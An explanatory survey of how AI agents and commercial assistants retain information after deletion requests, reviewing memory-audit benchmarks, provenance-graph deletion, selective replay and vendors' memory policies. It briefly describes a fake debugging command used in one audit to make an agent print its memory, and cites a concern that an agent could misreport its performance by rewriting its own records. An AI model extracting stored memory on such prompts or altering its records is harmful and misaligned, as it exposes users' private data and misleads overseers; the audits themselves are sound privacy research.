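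The manager with the cracked door would probably do better to keep the case, record that the shove broke the glass, and add how the robot should have opened the door. Deleting the case would leave the robot with no warning about glass doors. But if someone wants a recording erased, labeling it is not enough.

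## Audits of what survives a deletion

An auditor can measure what survives a deletion by comparing two agents. The first receives a record that is later deleted. The second, the control, never sees that record but receives a harmless one and goes through the same steps. Both agents have the same model and remaining records, and are tested with the same questions and scoring. If the first agent reveals the deleted information more often than the control, the difference comes from exposure to the record rather than from lucky guesses or knowledge in the model's weights.

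### Secrets that remain in summaries

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) used this design with invented codes as the secrets. It has two sets of 200 matched pairs, the second with unfamiliar wording and names. Some agents kept only the original records, while others also had a summary made before the deletion. The researchers deleted the record containing the secret, left any summary in place, and asked the agent for the secret once.

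When given summaries, the small language model Qwen2.5-7B gave the exact secret in 68 percent of cases in one set and 64 percent in the other. The controls never gave it, and neither did agents without summaries, so the summaries were the source.

The agent recovered about two thirds of the secrets on average, but none of the 50 in each set that were spread over several records. Of the other 150, it recovered 91 percent in one set and 85 percent in the other. The summaries were unusually faithful because the benchmark made them by joining the text of all the records word for word. This made the secrets certain to survive, so the experiment measured how often the model would repeat something it could still read.

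A further experiment tested whether the agent needs a complete copy of a secret to recover it. Each secret had three parts (a region, a code word and a number), and the memory held only the separate parts and a public rule for joining them. Three small models still reconstructed the full secret in 62 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test set, and the controls again never did. The models probably failed to recover the 50 scattered secrets in the main test because of how the benchmark presented the parts, not because they couldn't combine them.

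When Saleh and colleagues left the number out of memory, no model recovered a complete secret, but the models still gave the region in 66 to 100 percent of cases. An auditor who counted only complete secrets would have missed this.

Scoring caused a similar problem. In one version of the test, two models officially scored zero because they put their answers in a field the scoring program didn't read, although their replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. A reported zero is therefore hard to trust unless someone has searched the full replies.

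The benchmark also tested what happens when an agent saves a secret it has just revealed, a loop that Wang and colleagues call backflow. Qwen had recovered 76 secrets in one set. In a new session, it repeated 64 of them if it had saved nothing and all 76 if it had saved its answer. The other two models showed no consistent effect. A filter that blocked the agent from saving the exact secret prevented new copies, but Qwen still gave the secret in 64 to 68 percent of new sessions because the old summary remained.

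### Summaries written by a model

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a language model leaves secrets out of the summaries it writes, and what deletion then achieves. The researchers hid three random codes, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in each of 50 chat histories. The agent stored either the original messages, a list of key facts or a one-sentence summary of each session. After a deletion, the researchers asked the agent for the code directly, asked what it remembered about the user, and tried a fake debugging command meant to make it print its memory. The table shows the percentage of codes they recovered.

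| Model and what it stored | No deletion | Original message deleted | Summary cleaned too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, original messages | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, key facts | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, one sentence | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini, original messages | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini, key facts | 20 | 22 | 0 |

Summarizing removed most of the codes before anyone asked for a deletion. About 20 percent remained, and deleting the original message made no measurable difference to them. The 20 percent figure therefore measures how often the summary kept the code.

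Three ways of cleaning the summaries each reduced recovery to zero: rewriting them from the cleaned messages, purging the code from every layer of memory, and replacing the code with a redaction mark. The survey by Xu and colleagues lists recovery of 11 and 10 percent after rewriting, but the July 2026 version of the study reports zero.

This audit did not include a control agent that had never seen the code, but one was hardly necessary. There were about 5.6 billion possible codes, so such an agent would almost never guess the right one. Using random codes also limits the result, because Chen and colleagues counted only exact copies. A program can find and remove a random code wherever it appears, but a summary can restate a diagnosis or a preference in words that no search would match.

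### Following the links

If the agent keeps a provenance graph linking records to the summaries made from them, deleting a record can also remove those summaries. Saleh and colleagues tested this by removing every summary with a recorded link to the deleted record, then rebuilding it from the remaining records. Recovery of the secret fell to zero in every test where it had previously survived deletion.

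The paper calls this method an "idealized structural upper bound". The benchmark made every summary itself and recorded all of each summary's sources, so the method could find everything that contained the secret. An agent that uses the same method with an incomplete log can do no better, and it will do worse whenever the log lacks a link to a summary that repeats the secret.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured what incomplete links miss and the downsides of complete ones. Their language models wrote summaries and facts from long conversations that contained planted secrets, such as a new door code. For complete links, the system recorded everything in the model's prompt when the model wrote a memory. For comparison, they guessed the links by choosing the three prompt items most similar to the new memory.

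Their deletion method encrypts each memory with a key computed from the keys of everything that memory is linked to. Destroying the key of one message therefore makes every linked memory unreadable, including copies in backups. The researchers then simulated an attacker who steals all the files and the current keys. The table shows how many secrets the attacker could recover, fully or partly.

| Deletion method | 35 secrets, 1.5-billion-parameter writer | 71 secrets, 7-billion-parameter writer |
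|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 70 |
| Destroying only the deleted message's key | 22 | 67 |
| Following guessed links | 3 | 13 |
| Following complete links | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary deletion did badly partly because databases leave deleted text in their files until something overwrites it. Ameur and colleagues also read the code of Mem0, the memory system used in the earlier experiment on invented authors, and found that deleting a memory writes its old text into a history table.

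With guessed links, the attacker never got an exact secret but sometimes learned its topic, for example that someone had a new door code. The larger writer left more behind because it took better notes, copying the exact secret into a summary or fact for 60 of 71 secrets, compared with 14 of 35 for the smaller writer. Tests on small models may therefore understate how much a capable agent's notes preserve.

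Complete links are expensive because a memory can have many sources. If a user deletes a random share p of their messages, a memory that depends on f messages disappears with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᶠ

If 1 percent of messages are deleted, the chance that a memory loses at least one source is about 4 percent for a memory with four sources and 63 percent for one with 100. The larger writer model read a full session and some earlier summaries before writing each memory, so its memories had an average of 181.5 source messages. Deleting 1 percent of the messages destroyed 73 percent of those memories. When the same model wrote from only four messages at a time, the deletion destroyed 3.8 percent of its memories.

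Most of the destroyed memories never contained the deleted information. An agent can rewrite them from the surviving messages, which takes one model call for each affected session. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, deleting 1 percent of the messages lowered the quality of its answers, measured by word overlap, from 28.5 to 16.1 out of 100. Rewriting the lost memories raised the score to 26.9.

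### Records that imply what another record said

Following links from a deleted record won't find information that other records carry independently. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. Other messages, about ordinary business, mention the contract, the firm's owner, a dinner with her husband and his job. None of them states the secret, and the assistant didn't derive any of them from the message that did, but someone who reads them together can infer it.

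The researchers wrote 456 secrets of this kind into 15 simulated conversations averaging nearly 2,900 messages each. They tested five memory designs with four recent, low-cost language models. After deleting the message that stated the secret and everything derived from it, they asked a multiple-choice question in two ways, once with the assistant using its own search and once with the same model given all the surviving records related to the secret.

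The simplest design stored every message separately and wrote no summaries. Using their own search, its assistants answered 91 to 95 percent of the questions correctly before the deletion and 57 to 60 percent afterward. But when the same models were given the surviving evidence directly, they answered 96 to 99 percent correctly. Across all five designs, accuracy with the evidence provided was 85 to 99 percent. Much of the apparent forgetting came from the search failing to find evidence that was still stored.

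Zhang and colleagues then let the model choose ten more messages to delete from 20 that its search proposed. After these deletions, 39 to 76 percent of the secrets could still be recovered. Deleting about three well-chosen messages would have been enough to make a typical secret unrecoverable, but the search proposed only about half of the relevant messages. Raeesi and Roed had similarly found that deleted facts could still be recovered from neighboring database entries.

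These figures are consistent with exact deletion. In the design without summaries, deleting the message leaves the same store that the agent would have had if it had never seen the message. An agent that had never seen it could infer the secret just as well, so comparing the two would show no difference. Exact deletion undoes the agent's exposure to one record, but a person with a secret may want the agent to be unable to infer it at all, which can require deleting accurate and otherwise useful records. The researchers designed every secret to be inferable, so their results don't indicate how often ordinary secrets can be inferred.

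### Replaying a session without the record

It is hard to find everything a record influenced, so another approach is to go back to the moment before the record arrived and rerun the agent from there. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) works out when this gives exact deletion and how much computation it needs.

They treat the agent as a transition system, which means that each step turns one complete state into the next. The state after step t is

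Rₜ = F(Rₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here oₜ is what the agent observes at that step, such as a user's message, a retrieved memory or a tool's output. The function F covers everything the agent does in response. The state R includes the agent's notes, its unfinished plans and the language model's cache, which stores intermediate calculations for text the model has already processed so that it doesn't have to repeat them.

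Suppose a session has T steps and the record arrives at step τ. A never-exposed control, with states R′ₜ, starts in the same state as the real agent and gets the same observations, except that the record is missing at step τ. A deletion is exact if it turns the real agent's final state, R_T, into the control's, R′_T.

The two agents start alike and observe the same things before step τ, so their states are the same up to that point. This part of the session is the clean prefix. The control's first τ − 1 states don't need computing, because the real agent has already passed through them.

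From step τ on, every step reads a state that the record may have influenced. A later summary might not depend on the record, but the overseer can't prove this because the system doesn't track which parts of the state each calculation used. The overseer therefore has to treat everything from step τ on as a tainted suffix and discard it.

The method, called selective replay, restores the state from step τ − 1, removes the record from the observation at step τ, and reruns the remaining steps. Each rerun step starts from the control's state and receives the control's observation, so it produces the control's next state, and the two agents match exactly at step T.

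This takes T − τ + 1 steps, and Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can guarantee fewer. Their proof assumes that a method can only read saved states or run the agent forward. In the worst case, the record changes every state from step τ on, so the control shares no saved state later than the one at step τ − 1. Each run of F advances the agent by one step, so reaching step T from there takes T − (τ − 1) steps.

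If the record arrives at step 80 of a 100-step session, the overseer restores the state from step 79 and reruns steps 80 to 100, which takes 21 steps instead of the 100 needed to start over. If the record arrives at step 5, replay takes 96 steps and saves almost nothing. An old stored case also requires a long replay. If the delivery robot recorded a doorway in January and has used the recording ever since, the suffix contains everything the robot has done from January on.

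The limit applies only to methods of this kind. Subtraction can remove a deleted case's influence from a linear model, but nobody has a comparable shortcut for the state of a language-model agent.

### When replay is exact

One of the proof's three assumptions is that the agent is deterministic or the replay reuses the same random numbers. Otherwise two runs can differ even with identical inputs, and an auditor can require only that they behave alike on average.

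The replay must also use the observations the control would have received. A search of a saved database can return the same result twice, but a live website may have changed. User replies are harder to replay, because if the agent mentioned the record and the user responded to that, the log contains a reply the control would never have prompted. Later experience caused the same difficulty in episodic control.

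Finally, the agent must not have done anything irreversible after the record arrived. Yao and colleagues' system restores a saved copy of the software environment and only simulates consequential actions during the replay, so it doesn't send the same email twice. But the replay can't unsend the first email or repair the glass door.

When these conditions hold, the proof guarantees a match with the control, so the experiments mainly check that the software works. In all 450 test runs with matching random numbers, the replayed agent produced exactly the same text as the control. In sessions that ran for 12 turns after the record arrived, replay recomputed an average of 133 tokens, compared with 202 for a restart that reused the cache in the ordinary way and 1,235 for a full restart. The reduction from 202 to 133 tokens relied on perfect knowledge of which later turns were unrelated to the record,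 which a real log might not provide.

### Leakage in a running session

Yao and colleagues compared replay with simpler ways to make an agent forget, mostly using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They adapted tasks from three benchmarks. In LongMemEval, the information to be forgotten was a personal fact from the agent's memory, such as a home address. In ToolSandbox and AgentDojo, it came from a tool's output. The agent used this information in an answer, a summary or a plan before receiving the request to forget it.

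The table shows how often the target appeared in the agent's reply, its instructions to a tool or a new memory. For the last column, the researchers tried six prompts on each agent and counted a leak if any of them made the target appear. The range covers results on the three benchmarks.

| Method | LongMemEval | ToolSandbox | AgentDojo | Any of six prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 86% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
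| Record deletion | 86% | 100% | 97% | not tested |
| Instruction to forget | 38% | 72% | 0% | 100% |
| Source redaction | 84% | 94% | 39% | 73–97% |
| Removing the source and everything derived from it | 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Selective replay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the record from the memory bank had no effect because the agent had already read it during the session. Yao and colleagues say that the forget functions in deployed agents work this way. The test doesn't cover an agent that starts a new session after the deletion. Such an agent would do better unless it had saved notes from the old session.

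The instruction to forget seemed to work perfectly on AgentDojo, but only because the question there gave the agent no reason to mention the target. When asked what it had been told to forget, the agent revealed it in 87 to 100 percent of cases. Repeated questioning mattered much less in Saleh and colleagues' tests, where nearly all the recoveries came on the first question. Their agents had not been told to withhold anything, so cleverer questions had little to get around.

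Source redaction removes the record's text from the session but leaves the summaries and plans that the agent wrote from it. These summaries and plans still contained the target, often paraphrased.

The researchers also tried deleting only the record's tokens from the model's cache. The target still leaked in 13 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark, because the model had used the record to compute the cache entries for the text after it. The deletion also damaged the cache, so the agent's choices of tools and tool inputs were further from the control's than with no deletion at all.

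### Changed actions without a leak

A leak test checks whether an agent can be made to reveal something. An overseer who wants to correct behavior needs to know whether the record still affects what the agent does, which a leak test may not show. Removing the source and everything derived from it stopped every leak, but the agent still acted differently from the control. On a scale where 0 means identical use of tools, its average distance from the control was 0.22, compared with 0.37 with no deletion. The control had written its own summaries and plans without the record, while the agent had nothing to replace the ones deleted from its memory.

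Yao and colleagues used a preference to test the opposite case, an influence that never shows up in words. A user told the agent to avoid a certain provider and later withdrew the request. The agent then chose between that provider and a nearly equivalent one in 30 situations, each run with the options in both orders. The control, which had never been exposed to the request, avoided the provider 32 percent of the time because it had to pick one of the two.

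The agent avoided the provider every time after record deletion, just as it did with no deletion or with an instruction to forget. It avoided the provider 80 percent of the time after source redaction and 32 percent of the time after selective replay, which matched the control. The agent never mentioned the withdrawn preference under any method, so it would have passed a leak test in every case.

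The control matters more here than in the tests with secret codes. An agent that has never seen a random code almost never produces it, so any recovery is a sign of exposure. But an agent can avoid a provider without having seen the preference, so the 80 percent figure overstates the preference's effect. The 48-point gap between the redacted agent and the control is a better measure. The test is also sensitive because the options are nearly equivalent, so a slight leftover influence can change the choice. The same influence might have no effect if one provider were clearly better.

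Among these audits, only this experiment measured a lasting change in a choice. Saleh et al., Chen et al., Ameur et al. and Zhang et al. all measured information that someone could still recover. The preference also comes closest to a stored case, though it is a user's statement and not a record of something the agent tried.

In a variation, the researchers had the redaction methods also remove the excluded provider's name. When the method redacted the entire transcript, including the agent's own summary, the agent's avoidance of the provider fell from 100 percent to 35 percent, close to the control. With source redaction, it stayed at 80 percent because that method did not redact the summary. Searching for words can therefore work if the overseer knows the right ones and the search covers everything the agent wrote, but there may be no such word for the robot that shoves glass doors.

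## Observations of deployed assistants

The researchers who ran those audits could search everything their agents had stored, but users of commercial assistants see only the replies and a settings page. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) describes trying, as a user, to make three assistants forget a fact in August 2026. Each of them used the fact again.

### Three facts that came back

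In the ChatGPT example, a user shared a fact and then asked the assistant to forget it, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. Asking ChatGPT to forget something doesn't delete the message that contains it, so the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could presumably still read it. At the time, users could delete a whole conversation but not a single message.

Microsoft 365 Copilot stores facts about the user in a list called saved memories, which is separate from its chat history. When a user asked Copilot to remove a sensitive fact, the fact disappeared from the list and Copilot replied that it would not retain the information. Copilot later mentioned the fact anyway, because the original message was still in the chat history.

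Gemini lets users delete single prompts, but it still revealed a user's city after they deleted the exchanges that mentioned it. The user told Gemini 3.6 Flash to rely only on what they shared in the chat, then wrote that they lived in Paris. They asked whether there was a river nearby, whether they could swim "here", and which museums to visit. They then deleted the two exchanges that mentioned Paris, which left a reply about swimming in the Seine and another recommending the Louvre, the Musée d'Orsay and the Musée de l'Orangerie. When the user asked for a job application that named a preferred city, Gemini chose Paris. The fact had survived in derived state, because Gemini had used the deleted prompt to write both remaining replies.

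Ohrimenko gives one conversation for each product and doesn't say how often the same steps fail, so her examples show that a deleted fact can return, but not how likely that is. She reported the examples to the vendors, who acknowledged her reports.

### What users can delete

The vendors' instructions are consistent with these results. The table draws on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* as of 29 October 2026, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) as of 26 October, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* as of 23 November. For Copilot, it draws on Microsoft's page for administrators as of May 2026 and its page for users as of 25 October.

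| Assistant | What users can read | What remains after deleting a chat | What remains after deleting a memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary that may omit details | Separate saved memories | Mentions in chats, files and connected apps |
| Copilot | Saved memories | Saved memories | The original chats |
| Gemini | An editable summary | Copies that human reviewers have read | The original chats |
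| Claude | Every topic in its memory | Memory entries made from the chat | The original chats |

A ChatGPT user who wants to remove a fact completely has to find every copy, including those in archived chats and connected email. Disconnecting an email account stops ChatGPT from accessing it in the future, but past chats that used its contents remain.

Copilot also keeps details it has inferred from past chats. According to Microsoft's May page, these disappear within seven days, but only once the user has deleted every chat that mentioned them. In February, Microsoft (2026) gave users another method, deleting the saved memory and switching off personalization based on chat history. If users switch personalization back on within 30 days, Copilot restores the deleted details.

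Google tells users to delete a whole chat if they want Gemini to stop using it for personalization. In Ohrimenko's example, deleting the chat would also have removed the replies about the Seine and the museums. But if human reviewers have already read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

In the redesigned memory of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, deleting a chat no longer removes what Claude saved from it. In the older version, which Anthropic still described on 31 August 2026, Claude kept a summary of the user's chats, and a deleted chat dropped out of the summary within 24 hours. The newer version, announced that month in Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, keeps short files on separate topics and updates them during chats. Users can read, correct or delete each file, which makes a single memory easier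 to inspect.

### What an outsider can't see

Without access to a vendor's systems, an observer can't be sure how a fact came back. In the Gemini example, the remaining replies were enough to identify Paris. Gemini also uses the general area of a user's internet connection by default, but Ohrimenko ruled out that explanation because she was outside France at the time and isn't based there.

In the ChatGPT and Copilot examples, the surviving chat is the most likely source of the reappearing fact, but an outside observer couldn't distinguish this from a leftover summary or a slow deletion. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to spread through its systems, so a fact that reappears after an hour might be gone a week later.

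An assistant's silence is just as hard to interpret. ChatGPT has an option labeled "Don't mention this again", which makes the assistant less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the source. A fact that an assistant never mentions can still affect its choices, as the withdrawn preference did in the replay experiment.

Logs of every prompt would show which stored text the model had received, but not whether its weights also contained the same information. As of October 2026, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user's settings allow it. Google also trains its models on saved Gemini activity. Deleting a chat later wouldn't undo any training already done on it.

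Outsiders could get better evidence than single examples by opening many pairs of new accounts. In each pair, they would enter a fact in one account and then delete it, and never enter it in the other. Comparing the two accounts' replies would let them estimate how often a deleted fact still affects them, but it wouldn't show which copy of the fact was responsible.

### Deleting a message and everything made from it

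Ohrimenko's remedy is DeLLM, a program that sits between the user and a language model. The model starts a new session for every message, so the only parts of the conversation it can use are those that DeLLM puts in its prompt. DeLLM handles each new message in three steps:

1. It searches the stored messages and retrieves up to five that are similar to the new one. It ignores any with a similarity of 0.25 or less, where 1 is a perfect match.
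2. It sends the retrieved messages and the new one to the model, which writes a reply.
3. It stores the new message and the reply. In a provenance graph, it links the reply to every message in the prompt.

When the user asks to delete something, DeLLM finds the matching messages, follows the links forward from them, and deletes everything it reaches. If D(m) is the set of messages to delete along with message m, then

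D(m) = {m} ∪ D(r₁) ∪ D(r₂) ∪ … ∪ D(rₖ)

where r₁ to rₖ are the replies that the model wrote with m in the prompt. The rule applies again to each of those replies, so it also catches replies that depend on m only indirectly.

Ohrimenko illustrates this with an eight-message conversation in which a user and a model take turns, starting with the user. In message 1, the user writes "I live in Paris", and the model acknowledges this in message 2.

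| Reply | Messages in the prompt | Deleted with message 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | No |
| 8 | 1 and 7 | Yes |

Deleting message 1 also removes replies 2, 4 and 8. The process stops there because the model didn't use any of those replies to write another. Reply 6 and the user's messages 3, 5 and 7 stay. A search for messages about living in Paris would have found only messages 1 and 2. Replies 4 and 8 would have remained, and a reader could still work out the city from them.

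### Why more context means more deletion

DeLLM can keep reply 6 only because the model wrote it without seeing message 1. Most chatbots include the recent conversation in every prompt. If the prompt for each reply had contained all the earlier messages, deleting message 1 would have removed all four replies.

Limiting the prompt to the last five messages wouldn't solve the problem. Reply 8 would then depend on messages 3 to 7, which include reply 4, and the model wrote reply 4 after reading message 1. Ohrimenko lists the same four messages for deletion in this case, but by her definition reply 6 should also be deleted, since its prompt would have contained messages 1 to 5.

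Even if every prompt includes only the previous exchange, each reply depends on the one before it, so deleting one message removes every later reply. A running summary in every prompt has a similar effect, because deleting any of its source messages taints all the replies that used it. Ohrimenko suggests rebuilding summaries from the remaining messages and including them only when relevant.

An overseer could choose a less strict rule, such as deleting only the replies whose prompts contained the message itself. The overseer could also estimate how much the message influenced each reply and keep those it barely affected. Both approaches would keep more useful replies but could leave some of the information behind. The second would also require an attribution test, which is already difficult for a single action.

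The strict rule also misses some related messages. DeLLM doesn't record links between the user's own messages, so deleting "I live in Paris" would leave a remark about running beside the Seine. A broader search could find that remark, but might also lead to unrelated messages being deleted. Ohrimenko recommends showing users the full list of messages to be removed and asking them to confirm.

The strict rule also doesn't achieve exact deletion. After message 1 is deleted, the user's messages 3 and 7 have no replies. An assistant that had never been told about Paris would have answered both, and its later prompts could have included those answers.

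### How well DeLLM worked

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM with two small OpenAI models, gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-5-nano. One test used 100 invented people, each with ten personal facts. The user shared the facts, asked the assistant to remove one, and then asked about that fact and three others. The other test used the invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, with 40 facts to delete and 400 to keep.

For comparison, she ran the same models with no memory and with an ordinary chat memory that had an instruction to remove information when the user asked. The table gives the percentage of questions about the deleted facts that each system answered correctly, as judged by a language model.

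| Model and test | No memory | Ordinary memory, after request | DeLLM, before request | DeLLM, after request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano, people | 1 | 96 | 100 | 2.5 |
| gpt-4.1-nano, authors | 32.5 | 70 | 95 | 27.5 |
| gpt-5-nano, people | 1.7 | 98.5 | 100 | 2.5 |
| gpt-5-nano, authors | 35 | 95 | 92.5 | 37.5 |

The ordinary assistants mostly kept using facts they had been told to remove. For gpt-5-nano, accuracy on questions about the deleted authors rose from 89 to 95 percent after the deletion requests. Ohrimenko suggests this happened because each request repeated the fact, placing it closer to the question in the prompt. The same could happen when someone asks a commercial assistant to forget something.

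With DeLLM, accuracy on the deleted facts fell to about the level of a model with no memory. The differences on the author test were one or two questions out of 40. Ohrimenko found no answers left in the store and attributes the remaining correct answers to guessing. Some could also have come from the models' weights, because the benchmark has been public since 2024. A better control would have been a model that was never given the deleted facts but still had the others, since those might help it guess.

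Accuracy on the facts to be kept was 100 percent for both models in the test with invented people. In the author test, it rose from 83.5 to 89.3 percent for gpt-4.1-nano and from 76.3 to 85.3 percent for gpt-5-nano, perhaps because the search had fewer irrelevant facts to return. But these figures don't measure the method's main drawback, the loss of model replies such as a travel plan that used the deleted fact. The facts to be kept were in the user's own messages, which DeLLM can't reach by following links. Ohrimenko doesn't report how many model replies were deleted.

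DeLLM, which retrieves only a few messages, scored lower than the same models given the whole conversation. On questions about 100 long conversations between people, it scored 79 percent with gpt-4.1-nano and 69 percent with gpt-5-nano, compared with 84 and 76 percent for the models with the full text. On the author test, DeLLM scored higher than ordinary memory even before any deletion, at 89 versus 68 percent and 84 versus 82 percent.

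The simplest alternative to a provenance graph is to delete every message that resembles the target. Ohrimenko tried this on 20 of the invented people. When she deleted messages with a similarity above 0.2, the assistant still answered 9 percent of questions about the deleted facts, and its accuracy on the facts to be kept fell to 86 percent. Lowering the cutoff to 0.1 matched DeLLM's deletion rate but reduced that accuracy to 25.8 percent. The best cutoff also varied between datasets.

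In these tests, each request identified the message to delete. Real users often paraphrase, and DeLLM would then need its own similarity search to find where to start.

### DeChant's four proposals

The commercial assistants meet some of the conditions that DeChant proposed for agent memory in 2025 better than others.

Claude's memory comes closest to being readable, because users can open every topic in it. ChatGPT's summary may leave things out, and Copilot stores memories in a hidden mailbox folder that administrators can search. DeChant also wants people to be able to ask whether an agent has ever done a particular thing, or how one episode differed from another. The memory lists in these products mostly describe the user rather than the assistant's actions, so they contain few stored cases. Past chats come closer to the record he wants.

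**Open to additions and deletions.** All four assistants let users add and delete memories, but deleting a memory may leave other copies in place. DeChant also proposes letting people add examples of bad behavior as warnings. Similarly, the delivery robot's manager could label the cracked-door case instead of deleting it.

Claude users can turn memory off for a single chat, and ChatGPT users can start a temporary chat that ignores existing memories. These settings keep the model from using stored memories, but they can't remove what it has learned by training on users' chats. OpenAI also reserves the right to make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even when memory is off.

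**Not editable by the agent.** None of the four products fully meets this condition. Claude updates its topic files as people chat, Copilot merges related memories and updates old ones, and Gemini generates its own insights from past chats. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduced a new version of a background process that rewrites ChatGPT's memory. For example, the process can update a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that they went there in July 2026.

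DeChant worries that an agent could misreport its performance by changing its own records. If its reward depends on what it remembers doing, altering the memory may be easier than doing better. OpenAI allows edits because memories go out of date. An append-only memory could address both problems, because the agent would add a dated correction and leave the original for the user to inspect or delete. OpenAI offers a version history for saved memories on some plans, which is a step toward append-only memory.

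### Erasing a record without losing the audit trail

DeChant acknowledges that the memories people use to monitor an agent can also reveal private information about the people around it. For example, someone could use a household robot's memories to spy on the rest of the family. But he suggests that governments or companies could inspect an agent's memories to check that nobody had misused it. A user with complete control over those memories could delete the evidence of misuse.

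Current products don't resolve this conflict well. Microsoft stated in May 2026 that actions involving Copilot's memory create no entries in its audit log. Anthropic stated in November that it logs when an organization's owner turns memory on or off, but not when a member edits a memory. An investigator may therefore be unable to tell that someone deleted a memory. Some deleted content also survives for a time. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, and Google keeps reviewed chats for years.

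Ohrimenko notes that DeLLM could mark messages as removed instead of erasing them, so that they never enter another prompt. This would correct an assistant's behavior and preserve the evidence, but it wouldn't satisfy a person who wants the text erased.

An operator can erase content but keep an audit trail by storing the two separately. Suppose a tenant asks the delivery robot's operator to erase a recording of their office. The operator deletes the recording and everything the robot derived from it, but keeps a log entry with no images or descriptions. The entry might show that the robot stored record 4127 on March 3 and retrieved it on March 9, just before pushing a door, and that the operator deleted it and two summaries on March 12 at a tenant's request. The log should be append-only, so that neither the robot nor the operator can change existing entries.

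If people might dispute what the recording contained, the operator can add a keyed fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the recording and a random secret key. The tenant keeps the only copy of the key. Anyone who later has the key and a copy of the recording can check whether they match the code. The key is especially important for short text. Without it, someone could discover the text by computing fingerprints for "I live in Paris" and the same sentence with other cities until one matched.

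The log can still reveal sensitive information, such as that the robot was in that office on March 3, so the operator should restrict access to it and set a date for deleting it. The log also can't replace the recording in a counterfactual test. If the robot's push broke the door, then before erasing the recording, the operator should rerun the decision with and without it and log the result.
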